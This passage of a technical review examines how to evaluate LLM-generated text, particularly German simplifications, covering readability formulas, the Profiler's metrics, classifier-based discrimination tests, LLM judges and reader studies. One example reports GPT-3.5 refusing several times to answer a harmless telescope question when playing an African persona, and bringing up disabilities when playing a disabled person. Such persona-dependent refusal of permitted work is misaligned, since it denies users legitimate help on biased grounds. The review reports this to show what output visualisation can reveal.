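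A high simplicity score means a text follows the rules, but the rules aren't always helpful. One rule discourages the subjunctive, which German news writers use to mark what someone else has claimed. A model that drops the subjunctive without adding something like "the minister says" presents the claim as fact.

The readability index uses only the lengths of words and sentences. As the Lamarr Institute's *Let us be clear* explains about an older group of formulas, such measures capture difficulty only in the dimensions they count. The index has six components, each of which rescales a measurement between two fixed values:

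| Measurement | Value that gives 0 | Value that gives 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables per sentence | 12.37 | 24.12 |
| Sentences with more than 6 words | 41.77% | 67.42% |
| Sentences with more than 16 words | 22.10% | 52.59% |
| Sentences with more than 20 words | 21.90% | 64.67% |
| Syllables per word | 1.936 | 2.339 |
| Words with more than 3 syllables | 10.75% | 21.21% |

The Profiler averages the four sentence components and the two word components separately, then takes the mean of the two averages. High values mean difficult text. A final step reverses the direction and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

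FBR = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (50 − raw index)))

At least one of the constants looks like a misprint. Every sentence with more than 20 words also has more than 16, so a text's share of sentences over 20 words can't exceed its share over 16. Yet the value that gives 100 is 64.67 percent for sentences over 20 words and 52.59 percent for sentences over 16.

The paper also gives no value for k, which controls how steep the curve is. Two texts with raw indices of 10 and 30 score 0.88 and 0.73 when k = 0.05, but both scores round to 1.00 when k = 1.

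The thresholds also make the index jump when a text is short. The two sentences of the concise text have five and seven words. If a German version had the same lengths, half its sentences would exceed six words. Deleting "So" from the second sentence would reduce that share to zero and lower the raw index by about 24 points, not counting small changes in the other components. In a five-sentence text, one word can still change the index by almost 10 points. It is safer to pool the sentences of many outputs before calculating the percentages.

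The profile includes average sentence length as a separate metric because it helped a classifier recognise some of the prompts. It overlaps with the readability index and with the simplicity rule on long sentences, so splitting one long sentence can improve all three scores. Counting these as three separate improvements would overstate the gain. The metrics aren't interchangeable, though. Prompts that listed simplicity rules produced the shortest sentences, but prompts that named a target audience got better readability scores, presumably because the words were shorter.

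For coherence, the Profiler turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences. This rewards staying on topic, but it rewards repetition even more, so a text that repeats one sentence five times gets the highest possible score. A one-sentence simplification has no neighbouring sentences to compare, so the toolkit needs a default value for it. Klöser and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can also penalize a sensible reordering.

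A developer can trace some Profiler scores to particular pieces of text, such as a spelling mistake or a long sentence. For the NLI metrics and coherence, a developer can find the sentences that produced a low score but not the reason the model gave it. The Profiler paper's description of every score as traceable is therefore only partly true of these metrics.

### Statistical metrics for open-ended text

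A model that continues a story has no source text whose facts it should keep, so researchers often measure statistical properties of the writing instead. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2024) applies three such measures to more than 1.8 million continuations.

Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. For sequences of two, three and four words, it divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then multiplies the three fractions. The text "the bank raised rates the bank raised rates" scores 4/7 × 4/6 × 4/5, or about 0.30. A text that never repeats a two-word sequence scores 1. In simplification, this metric can penalize good writing, since many readers find a text easier when it uses the same term throughout.

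Perplexity measures how predictable the words are to a language model. It is exp(−m), where m is the model's average log probability per word. If every word has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Researchers usually treat lower values as better, although very repetitive text also scores low because it is predictable.

Their third metric, coherence, is the average log-probability of the continuation given the prompt, computed with the language model OPT. It has little to do with the Profiler's metric of the same name. If the perplexity of the continuation were computed with the same model and also conditioned on the prompt, it would equal exp(−coherence), so the two metrics would contain the same information. They can differ if they use different models or contexts, but a developer should check whether they do before including both in a profile.

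These metrics work for any topic and don't require a list of style rules, but they don't check whether a text is factually accurate. Garces Arias and colleagues combine all three into one score and report it for continuations of a biography of Headlam, an Australian air force officer. The continuation from GPT2-XL, a small, old model, gave Headlam a fictitious American military career and scored 86.69, while the human-written continuation scored 87.33.

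Combining the metrics also made human ratings necessary again, because Garces Arias and colleagues chose the three weights, three ideal values and three penalties that best matched people's judgments. Comparing configurations on each metric separately rarely produced a clear winner. Among 62,481 pairs of configurations tested on Wikipedia articles, only 75 had one configuration that beat the other on all three metrics in at least 90 percent of the texts. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares systems on several metrics without setting weights. The test can include human ratings as a criterion, using only their order.

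Some properties, such as diversity, exist only in a collection of texts. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of a collection with those of a reference collection. Fidelity is high if each text is close to something in the reference, and diversity is high if the texts cover the reference evenly. For example, suppose half of the reference texts are about politics and half about sport, with the distance between the topics set at 1. A system that writes only about politics has a perfect fidelity of 1, but its diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The low diversity score would expose a system that produces good texts of only one kind, which no average of individual scores can do. However, the developer needs a suitable reference collection, and a distance between embeddings gives little indication of what to change.

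### Criteria graded by an LLM judge

Many qualities of generated text can't be calculated with a formula. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. About 60 percent said they often start with automatic metrics, but some found that the metrics didn't fit their problem. One wondered how to quantify an empathetic reaction. Klöser and colleagues list tone, engagement and trust among the qualities the Profiler doesn't cover.

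An LLM judge can measure qualities that other metrics miss by scoring text against specific criteria, such as one for condescension. Developers can write these criteria themselves or derive them from people's comments on earlier outputs.

A judge's grades are less transparent than simple counts. Anyone can check a fall in average sentence length from 12 words to 9 by recounting the words, but if a judge's grade for tone falls from 80 to 70, the texts may have become worse or the provider may have updated the judge. The developer should therefore keep the judge's version fixed and regrade a few old texts from time to time. Requiring the judge to quote the passage behind each deduction also helps, because a person can check the quotation, though the judge's explanation may still differ from whatever produced the grade.

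For sentence length or spelling, a judge adds cost and uncertainty but little else. It makes more sense to use simple counts where they exist and save the judge for qualities such as tone.

### Comparing many outputs by eye

All the metrics so far require someone to choose in advance which quality to measure. Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, start from the outputs instead. They generate many responses under each configuration and use software to find recurring topics, grammatical styles and formatting. A heatmap then uses colour to show how strongly each feature (row) appears in each response (column).

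In one demonstration, GPT-3.5 responded 50 times per assigned persona to a question about how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye. When it played a physically disabled person, it repeatedly brought up physical disabilities, which had nothing to do with the question. When it played an African person, it refused to answer several times, and these refusals appeared as almost empty columns. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a developer is unlikely to have thought of a metric for either problem in advance.

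A language model writes the labels for the topics and styles, so a label can be misleading even when the pattern is real. The software finds a common set of features by analysing all configurations together, so adding a configuration can change that set. This makes the heatmaps less suitable than fixed metrics for following a system over several months. The heatmaps show that configurations differ, but the developer has to decide whether a difference matters.

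Reif and colleagues tested when such pictures help. Their tool, GROVE, draws many outputs as overlapping paths through a graph, so that shared phrases merge and differences branch off. In three online studies with 40 to 47 participants each, people were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more diverse. They did better with a plain list of the texts when they had to find specific differences or understand a single set. A profile should probably include the texts, or at least the outputs with the most extreme scores.

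### What a radar chart shows

Klöser and colleagues consider drawing the profile a core part of their method. They use a radar chart (or spider diagram), which places the metrics on spokes around a centre and joins the scores into a polygon. They argue that developers can take in the polygon's shape at a glance but would struggle with a long list of numbers.

There is some support for this. The experts interviewed for *MetricsVis* (2019), a tool for reviewing the work of public safety staff, found that a related chart made extreme values quick to spot, though it showed exact values less precisely than a table. A radar chart of the Profiler's example makes the spelling mistakes in the worst text obvious. (That example is an easy one, because the text is visibly garbled. A fluent text with one reversed fact would have almost the same shape as a good one.)

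The shape depends on the order of the spokes, however. The area of a radar chart with n spokes is

½ × sin(360° / n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

where each r is a score. Each score is multiplied by its neighbours, so its effect depends on what they happen to be. Suppose a configuration scores 1 on three metrics and 0.2 on three others. With the high scores next to each other, the polygon covers 41 percent of the full hexagon. With high and low scores alternating, it covers 20 percent. The order can also be useful. In a user study by Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, people grouped similar charts more successfully when unlike measurements were neighbours, which produced spikier shapes. Whatever order the developer chooses, it has to stay the same in every chart.

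Area also exaggerates high scores, as *Visualising high-dimensional state spaces with "Tuple Plots"* (2019) notes. Doubling every score quadruples the area. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) recommends the origami plot, which places an extra spoke of fixed length between each pair of metrics so that their order no longer affects the area. But the area is then proportional to the sum of the scores, so a developer who compares origami plots by size is using a single number in which every metric counts equally.

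Context-dependent qualities are hard to show on any chart where further out looks better. A longer text isn't necessarily better, and high coverage may be wrong for readers who need only the main point. A row of bars with the target range marked on each would show whether a configuration's texts are too long or too short, and its appearance wouldn't depend on which metrics are next to each other.

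## Testing whether a profile can tell systems apart

A developer who builds a profile needs evidence that its scores change when the system changes. Klöser and colleagues get this evidence from the discrimination test, in which a classifier uses only a text's metrics to predict which configuration produced the text. If the classifier does better than guessing on texts outside its training data, the configuration must have some effect on the metrics.

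### How the experiment worked

The source texts were 826 five-sentence excerpts from German Wikipedia. They appear to come from a set of 1,000 that Klöser and colleagues selected so that rare difficulties, such as negation and technical terms, would turn up often. Three sizes of Gemma, a family of openly available models from Google, simplified every excerpt. The models have 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (1B, 4B and 12B), and each worked with six prompts:

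- a plain request to simplify
- a request that named a target audience
- a list of linguistic rules, in one version with worked examples and in one without
- an instruction to preserve the content, again with and without worked examples

Three models and six prompts make 18 configurations, which produced 14,868 simplifications.

Klöser and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each yes-or-no question, such as whether the 1B model wrote a text. Each classifier multiplies the profile's 23 features by weights, adds the results and converts the total t into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). For comparison, they also trained classifiers on only six features related to length. Counting words is easy, so a profile that requires an NLI model and a grammar checker should do better than this baseline.

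Accuracy is a poor measure for some of these questions. Only three of the 18 configurations used the audience prompt, so a classifier that answers "no" every time is right 83 percent of the time. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the wanted texts that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

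A classifier that always answers "no" gets an F1 of zero because it finds nothing. For the audience prompt, the published scores imply that in a set of 600 texts, 100 of them from audience prompts, the classifier finds about 37 of the 100 and wrongly picks about 18 others. Its precision is 67 percent, its recall is 37 percent and its F1 is about 48 percent.

### How much the profile adds to length

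| Texts to find | Share of all texts | Accuracy | F1, full profile | F1, length baseline | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1/6 | 84.4% | 39.1% | 35.2% | 3.9 |
| Audience prompt | 1/6 | 86.6% | 48.2% | 0.0% | 48.2 |
| Rules prompt | 1/3 | 78.9% | 64.6% | 62.4% | 2.2 |
| Content prompt | 1/3 | 80.7% | 67.1% | 61.1% | 6.0 |
| 1B model | 1/3 | 81.7% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 6.2 |
| 4B model | 1/3 | 66.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.4 |
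| 12B model | 1/3 | 80.1% | 67.0% | 63.5% | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract reports F1 scores of up to 71.9 percent and an improvement of more than 48 points over simple baselines, but these figures come from different rows of the results. The 71.9 percent is for the 1B model, where the length baseline already reached 65.7. The 48-point improvement is for the audience prompt, where the baseline scored zero. Everywhere else the gain is about 2 to 6 points, so length alone accounts for most of the classifiers' performance.

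The baseline's F1 of zero is a little misleading. Random guessing gets an F1 of 16.4 percent, so the baseline did worse than chance on F1, even though its accuracy was much higher (83.2 percent against 71.8). A classifier gets this result by predicting "no" for every text. Logistic regression normally predicts "yes" only when the probability exceeds one half. If a text's length raised the probability of an audience prompt from 17 to 40 percent, the prediction would still be "no", and F1 would stay at zero despite the useful information. The full profile gained only 3.4 points in accuracy, and some of its 48-point gain in F1 may come from pushing probabilities over the threshold. It would be fairer to report how often a random audience text gets a higher probability than a random other text.

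Klöser and colleagues also reran the classifiers without average sentence length. F1 fell from 48.3 to 24.9 percent for the audience prompt and from 64.6 to 52.1 percent for the rules prompt. The remaining 22 features identified the rules prompt less well than the baseline's six length features did (62.4 percent). The baseline presumably includes sentence length or something close to it. If so, sentence length can't identify the audience prompt by itself, because the baseline failed completely there. It probably helps in combination with readability, since the audience prompt produced the best readability scores but not the shortest sentences.

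Klöser and colleagues chose to include sentence length after it succeeded in these same experiments, so testing it on configurations they did not use to make that choice would give a fairer estimate of its value.

*RECOM* (2026) reports a similar pattern with length in an unrelated setting, where LLM judges graded five small chat models on their answers to questions from Reddit. The judges' faithfulness grades barely separated the models, and their relevance grades roughly followed the average length of the answers.

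### The 4B model and other close comparisons

The classifier for the 4B model identified only about 2 percent of that model's texts. Klöser and colleagues attribute this to the type of classifier, because the 4B model's scores lie between those of the other two. A logistic regression can't isolate a middle range. If the three models typically wrote 40, 60 and 80 words, it could split the texts at 50 words or at 70, but either cutoff would group the 4B texts with another model's.

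If this explanation is right, the problem should disappear when the classifier separates only two models at a time, and it largely does. In the table below, guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Comparison | Accuracy, full profile | Accuracy, length baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1B or 4B | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| 4B or 12B | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| 1B or 12B | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| Rules prompt, with or without examples | 63.2% | 59.5% |
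| Content prompt, with or without examples | 77.3% | 76.5% |

The explanation is convincing, and the failure shouldn't count against the metrics. A single logistic regression choosing among all three sizes could probably have avoided it, because each size would have its own weighted sum and the 4B sum would only have to exceed the other two in the middle range.

The last two rows are closer to a developer's daily work, in which the model stays the same and the prompt changes slightly. Adding worked examples to the content prompt evidently changed the length of the outputs, because the length baseline scored 76.5 percent. The full profile scored 0.8 points higher, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score. With the rules prompt, the change was harder to detect and the profile helped more.

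Each excerpt appears 18 times in the data, once per configuration, and Klöser and colleagues don't state whether they kept those 18 outputs together when they divided the texts for training and testing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) kept all outputs for the same prompt together, so no prompt appeared in both training and testing. Separating the outputs would probably make little difference for the Profiler, because a logistic regression with 23 features has little capacity to memorise 826 excerpts.

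A more useful idea from the same work is to remove the influence of the source. A difficult excerpt leads to long sentences whichever configuration simplifies it, and this variation between sources hides the differences between configurations. Modarres and colleagues took the embedding of each response and subtracted the average embedding of all the models' responses to that prompt. This raised accuracy in identifying which of eight model families produced a response from 66 to 84 percent. A developer with outputs from every configuration for every source could do the same with the metrics by subtracting the source's average from each text's score.

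### Why passing the test doesn't show quality

The test can't detect a metric that runs backwards. Suppose a developer accidentally inverts the readability score, so that a text with 80 points now gets 20. If w is the metric's weight and m its value, then

w × m = 100w + (−w) × (100 − m)

If a metric is inverted, the classifier can reverse the sign of its weight, adjust the constant and classify every text as before. F1 stays the same, but a developer who reads the inverted profile would praise the hardest texts. Swapping the names of two metrics also leaves F1 unchanged, because the classifier doesn't use the names.

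The paper's printed formula for content coverage tests entailment in the wrong direction. Coverage is one of the two features that best characterise the audience prompt in the paper's analysis, but either a correct or a reversed metric could produce that result.

A feature can also pass without measuring anything readers care about. If one configuration opened every simplification with "In simple words", a metric that counted this phrase would identify it perfectly. Real models have many such habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on words and two-word phrases from five chat models. It identified the right model 85.5 percent of the time, partly because ChatGPT often uses "certainly" and Claude often uses "according to". A stronger classifier was right about half the time when given only the first token (a word or part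 of a word) of a response.

Sun and colleagues also removed the punctuation and formatting from each response and shuffled its words. A classifier trained on these scrambled texts still chose the right model 89 percent of the time. Newer models are just as easy to recognise. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a classifier identified political analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with an F1 of at least 99 percent.

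It is even possible to tell apart models that are about equally good. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three 1B models on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the data. The models had similar scores on reasoning benchmarks, yet a logistic regression on counts of word pieces picked the right one 44.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33.3. (The benchmarks didn't measure writing quality, so some difference there remains possible.)

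There are much better reasons to trust the Profiler's metrics than to trust counts of "certainly", but those reasons come from linguistics and from earlier tests of tools such as NLI models. The discrimination test adds nothing to them. A high F1 also measures the profile as a whole, so it can't show that all 23 features contribute, and the paper reports the effect of removing only one.

The opposite mistake is to drop a metric because it doesn't help the classifier. If none of the current configurations makes factual errors, the contradiction metric can't tell them apart. A developer who removed it would get no warning when a later version started to reverse facts.

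### What a developer gains from sensitivity

Klöser and colleagues can answer much of this by pointing out that they present the Profiler as a tool for seeing how one system differs from another. A developer who has just changed a prompt needs to see that. Suppose the new prompt asks for shorter sentences. The developer has already decided that shorter is better for the intended readers and only wants to know whether the output changed accordingly. A metric that didn't respond to the change would be useless for this, however well it correlated with human ratings in general.

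Correlation with ratings is also least reliable for the comparisons developers make most often, such as between two versions of one prompt, which are likely to have close scores. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, has a correlation near zero with human judgments when it ranks systems with very similar scores.

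The experiment's modest accuracies also understate what a profile can detect, because the classifier judged one text at a time, while a developer compares whole batches. With the rules prompt, the classifier recognised the presence of worked examples from a single text 63 percent of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common in both directions, a majority vote over 51 texts from the same configuration would be right about 97 percent of the time.

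This defence works best for simple counts. Average sentence length is exactly what its name says, so a developer who asked for shorter sentences can accept a lower number as success. The defence is weaker for coverage or coherence, where a change in the score might have nothing to do with the named quality.

The developer also has to know how large a difference could arise without any real change. Klöser and colleagues compare the profile with random guessing and with length, but they don't report a comparison between two batches from the same configuration, where the classifier should do no better than chance. Sun and colleagues came close to such a check when they varied only how a model sampled its words. Their strong classifier chose correctly between two sampling methods 50 to 60 percent of the time, at or slightly above chance. A developer could run the current prompt twice and treat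 any differences in the metrics as the noise level that a new prompt has to exceed.

### Connecting the differences to readers

Companies that test changes to websites have faced the same problem. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) requires a metric to have sensitivity, meaning that it detects an effect when there is one, and directionality, meaning that it rises when a change helps users and falls when it harms them. The discrimination test covers only sensitivity. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) observed a trade-off between the two properties, so improving one can weaken the other.

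Researchers who evaluate search engines have long used a measure similar to the discrimination test, called discriminative power, which is how often a metric finds a significant difference between two systems. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) uses it partly because it needs no extra human annotation, which also makes this kind of test attractive for German simplification. But the paper treats the result as evidence of reliability and tests separately whether the metrics measure what they should.

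*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether traits can both tell two chat models apart and predict human preferences. The system finds traits on which the models differ, such as friendliness or the use of bold type, and LLM judges decide which response in each pair has more of each trait. One linear classifier then uses these judgments to predict which model wrote which response, and another uses them to predict which response people preferred. The paper gives frequent use of the letter "e" as an example of a trait that might distinguish the models without predicting preferences.

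On votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, the traits identified the model 80 percent of the time but predicted the preferred response only 61 percent of the time. A fixed list of ten common traits identified the model less often (72 percent) but predicted preferences about equally well, so being better at telling the models apart apparently did not help predict what people liked. The direction of a trait's effect also depended on the task. Humour was associated with winning votes in writing tasks and with losing votes in science and mathematics.

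A simplification developer could run a similar test with comprehension as the outcome. For each source text, some target readers would read the output of one configuration and others the output of another, and all would answer the same questions. A second model would then predict the difference in correct answers from the differences in the metrics. The developer should test this model on configurations left out of the training data, because a profile is meant to guide decisions about versions that don't exist yet. The developer can also check whether a metric moves in the right direction without readers, by deliberately damaging texts as in *AutoMetrics* (2025), but only for faults the developer already knows how to create.

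The comprehension test loses part of the discrimination test's saving, although a developer could reuse the results for many later versions. It also doesn't prove that a metric measures the cause of better understanding. If one configuration writes shorter sentences and also explains its terms, sentence length could predict comprehension even if only the explanations helped readers. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their traits, since an answer may seem engaging because it is accurate. The developer can reduce this risk by changing one property at a time, for example by splitting long sentences while keeping the word choice the same.

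## Testing whether each metric measures the quality it names

A metric can pass the discrimination test under the wrong name, so the developer has to check its validity separately. Three questions cover most of what there is to check:

- Do people who judge the same quality in the same texts give similar scores?
- Does the score predict what happens to readers, such as how easily they read or how much they understand?
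- When two qualities differ in a text, do the metrics named after them differ too?

The evidence a metric needs depends on its name. A metric called "average sentence length" needs almost no evidence. If the developer relabels the same number "difficulty", the name implies something about readers, and all three questions apply.

### Agreement with raters

Korobeynikova and colleagues ran the closest test for German simplification, using a metric they built called DETECT. They had six language models simplify 100 sentences of Austrian news and three small LLMs grade the results for simplicity, preservation of meaning and fluency. They then trained a neural network to predict those grades. They tested it by having three German-speaking experts grade 360 simplifications of 60 other sentences on the same criteria.

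The table shows how closely each automatic method followed the experts' average marks.

| Quality | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Highest correlation to expect | DETECT | LLM judges | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Meaning | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The third column is an estimate of how well a perfect metric would do. Experts who disagree leave noise in their average, and no metric can predict noise. If one expert's marks have a reliability of α, the average of three experts has a reliability of 3α / (1 + 2α), and the highest correlation to expect is the square root of that. For simplicity, this gives 0.64 and then 0.80. (The calculation treats Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability of a single expert, which is only approximately right.)

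Low agreement among the experts therefore does little to explain why the figure is only 0.32. Dividing by 0.80 to correct for the noise raises it only to 0.40. The low figure for fluency is easier to explain, because more than half of the outputs got full marks, which left little variation to predict.

DETECT learned to reproduce the LLM judges' simplicity scores it was trained on, with a correlation of 0.82, but those judges barely agreed with the experts about simplicity. BERTScore, a general-purpose metric, correlated better with the experts' simplicity marks (0.42) than DETECT did (0.32), even though DETECT was trained to measure simplicity. With 360 outputs, part of this gap could be due to chance, but the result does not support DETECT's score as the better measure of simplicity.

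The result for meaning is much better, but a correlation of 0.68 can hide the errors that matter most. Most outputs with low total marks from the experts did not get low marks from DETECT, and these misses were most common for meaning. The LLM judges also missed bad outputs, giving total scores between 40 and 100 to a cluster that the experts scored below 20. A developer who wants to screen out texts like the one with the lowered interest rate needs to know what share of the bad texts a metric catches at a given threshold, which the correlation doesn't show.

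The total score can also mislead. If any of the three marks is below 25, the total is the lowest mark. Otherwise it is 40 percent meaning, 40 percent simplicity and 20 percent fluency. The total mostly reflects meaning, with which it has a correlation of 0.88, so good agreement on the total (an alpha of 0.75) is weak evidence that raters agree about simplicity.

DETECT may simply have learned from poor judges, and a well-chosen linguistic measure might do better. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) tested this on English by comparing 1,066 linguistic features and eight readability formulas with crowdworkers' marks for 600 simplified sentences and three judges' marks for 500 simplified paragraphs.

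The measure that correlated best with simplicity was the change in the number of conjunctions for sentences (0.22) and the change in the number of words for paragraphs (0.30). None of the eight formulas made the top ten for simplicity in either dataset. The two top correlations overstate the relationship because they are the highest of more than a thousand. If the measures were all unrelated to simplicity and to one another, the highest correlation on 500 texts would still be about 0.15 by chance.

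Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a clear definition of what it is trying to measure. That seems right, and it limits what comparing a metric with ratings can prove. If some raters take "simple" to mean short and others take it to mean well explained, a metric that captures either meaning perfectly will agree only moderately with their average rating. The developer would do better to choose one meaning, write it down and test whether text that is simple in that sense helps readers.

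### How easily people read

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested readability scores against eye movements instead of opinions. When a text is easy, people tend to look at each word for less time, skip more words and jump back less often. The study used recordings of 638 adults, 360 of them native speakers, reading English news articles. Language teachers had written a simpler version of every paragraph, and about 106 people read each version.

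A paragraph on an unfamiliar topic may be slow to read however simply someone writes it. To remove this influence, the researchers compared changes between the two versions of a paragraph:

r = correlation of (score of original − score of simplified) with (ease of original − ease of simplified)

A good readability score should change most for the paragraphs where simplification helped readers most. Simplification helped on average, with native speakers spending 12 milliseconds less on each word they looked at and non-native speakers 32 milliseconds less.

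The 20 scoring methods tested included old formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease, trained models, two commercial systems used in education, and six language models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most correlated weakly with the change in reading ease, and many of these correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The newer methods were no better than the older ones. Stronger language models have appeared since, so a developer who wants to use one for scoring would have to repeat the test.

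Four plain properties of words did better in most comparisons: their length, their frequency, their surprisal and their entropy. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits. Entropy is the surprisal the model expects before it sees the word, so it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. Surprisal was the best predictor overall. It also determines a text's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the text's average surprisal.

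Most readability formulas include word length, yet they did worse than word length alone, apparently because the usual formulas also include sentence length, which weakened the measure. The two formulas that held up best, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, also follow word length most closely. Many formulas also looked better when the researchers stopped controlling for topic, which suggests that the formulas partly reflect what a text is about.

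The Profiler's readability index also combines word length and sentence length, so the same could be true of it. Reporting the two components separately would take no extra computation and let a developer test each one. Average surprisal would be a sensible addition. In the English study, a model with 70 million parameters was enough to compute it, and surprisal from larger models tended to predict reading ease slightly less well.

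This evidence alone doesn't justify dropping the German index. German forms long compounds that English would write as several words, so word length may relate to reading ease differently in German. The readers were adults from the general population, and the researchers say that people with reading and cognitive impairments still need to be tested. They also note that eye movements reflect interest and familiarity as well as ease.

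### What people understand

Easier reading doesn't guarantee better understanding. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which adult native speakers read simplified texts with clearly less effort but didn't answer questions about them any better. For people who struggle to understand the original, comprehension matters more than reading ease.

Säuberli et al. compared several ways of measuring how easy a text is to understand, with 18 readers with intellectual disabilities and 18 readers without, mostly current or former students. Each of the 12 German texts had three versions: the original, one simplified by trained simplifiers and one simplified by an automatic system. Nobody read the same text twice. The researchers assumed that the trained simplifiers' versions were easier than the originals, so a useful measure had to distinguish between the two.

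For the readers with disabilities, multiple-choice questions worked best and difficulty ratings worked worst. Säuberli et al. suggest that these readers varied widely in ability and that some lost motivation. Someone who has stopped reading can still give a text any rating, but their answers to the questions will be no better than guesses.

The two groups also disagreed about the automatic versions. The readers with disabilities rated them slightly easier than the originals, while the other group saw no difference. The other group also answered the questions slightly less well with the automatic versions. Current language models would easily beat this older system, but the disagreement still matters for validation. A metric tuned to the students' marks could penalize texts that the intended readers find no harder.

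Reading speed was even less reliable. Readers with disabilities averaged 203 words per minute and the other readers averaged 168, because some of the first group skimmed or skipped the texts. They tended to go through the originals fastest. In the eye-tracking study, skipping words counted as a sign of ease, but here it more plausibly meant that people had given up. They knew the text would appear again with the questions, so they lost little by skipping it at first. Any metric validated on reading speed for this audience could give high scores to texts that people don't read.

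Comprehension questions can also fail to distinguish an easier text from a harder one. The readers without disabilities answered 92.8 percent correctly, and on 25 of the 48 questions every one of them was right, so those questions could not show a difference between texts. The readers with disabilities answered 47.5 percent correctly, where guessing would give about 25 percent. That leaves more room for differences to appear, but only six of these readers saw each version of a text. Six readers answering four questions each give 24 answers per version, which is far too few to test a metric text by text, because chance could easily shift the share of correct answers by 10 points or more.

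The answer key also determines which metric a test can validate. Säuberli et al. marked answers to the automatic versions according to what those versions contained, and dropped nine questions whose answers the system had left out. That was reasonable for measuring how understandable the texts were, but under this key a reader of the faulty inflation text would get full marks for answering that interest rates fell. Under a key based on the source, that answer would be wrong, and the test could help validate a metric for contradictions or coverage. Because a text can be easy to understand and still be false, a developer can mark the same answers with both keys.

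Tests with target readers can also correct individual rules. Säuberli et al. cite work by Bock and Lange in which 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any trouble with negation or personal pronouns. Both are often considered too difficult for this group, and the Profiler's simplicity score includes a rule against negation. That rule may lower the score of a text that is good for these readers.

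### Several names for one impression

Suppose an LLM judge gives a simplification 90 for simplicity, 88 for meaning and 91 for fluency. The text may be good in all three ways, or the judge may have based all three scores on one favorable overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect.

The DETECT data can be used to tell the difference because experts and LLM judges graded the same outputs. The experts' marks for simplicity and meaning had a correlation of only 0.25, or about 0.33 after correcting for noise in the marks, so the two qualities varied fairly independently. Among the LLM judges' marks, the correlations between criteria ranged from 0.82 for simplicity and meaning to 0.94 for simplicity and fluency. If the experts' marks are even roughly right, correlations this high can't have come from the texts.

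This problem is especially serious for simplification, because people usually simplify a text by leaving something out. The concise inflation text should score high on simplicity and low on coverage. If a judge gave it similar scores on both, the developer would not see that they have to choose between the two.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in chat evaluation. Four LLM judges compared answers to Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

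They also predicted each verdict from the five separate scores to test whether the criteria explained those verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's scores left 26 percent of the variation unexplained, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores left up to 90 percent unexplained when it answered without reasoning first. A developer who read such a profile to find out why the judge preferred one text would often get the wrong answer. Converting the verdicts into Bradley-Terry scores for the benchmark almost completely hid this problem, because the criteria then appeared to explain 99.8 percent of the variation.

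A common remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge's mark for one can't influence its mark for the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests as its main method for this reason. This approach is sensible but may not be enough. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time, the marks changed considerably, but the ranking of the chat models stayed much the same.

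Strongly overlapping marks are not inevitable with LLM judges, however. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay marking as the correlation that remains between criteria after a statistical adjustment. On one set of essays, the median for 12 LLM judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher human figure on either set. The judges behind DETECT had only seven or eight billion parameters, and Korobeynikova and colleagues suspect that larger ones would do better. A developer has to measure the overlap for the specific judge and task, preferably alongside human marks for the same texts.

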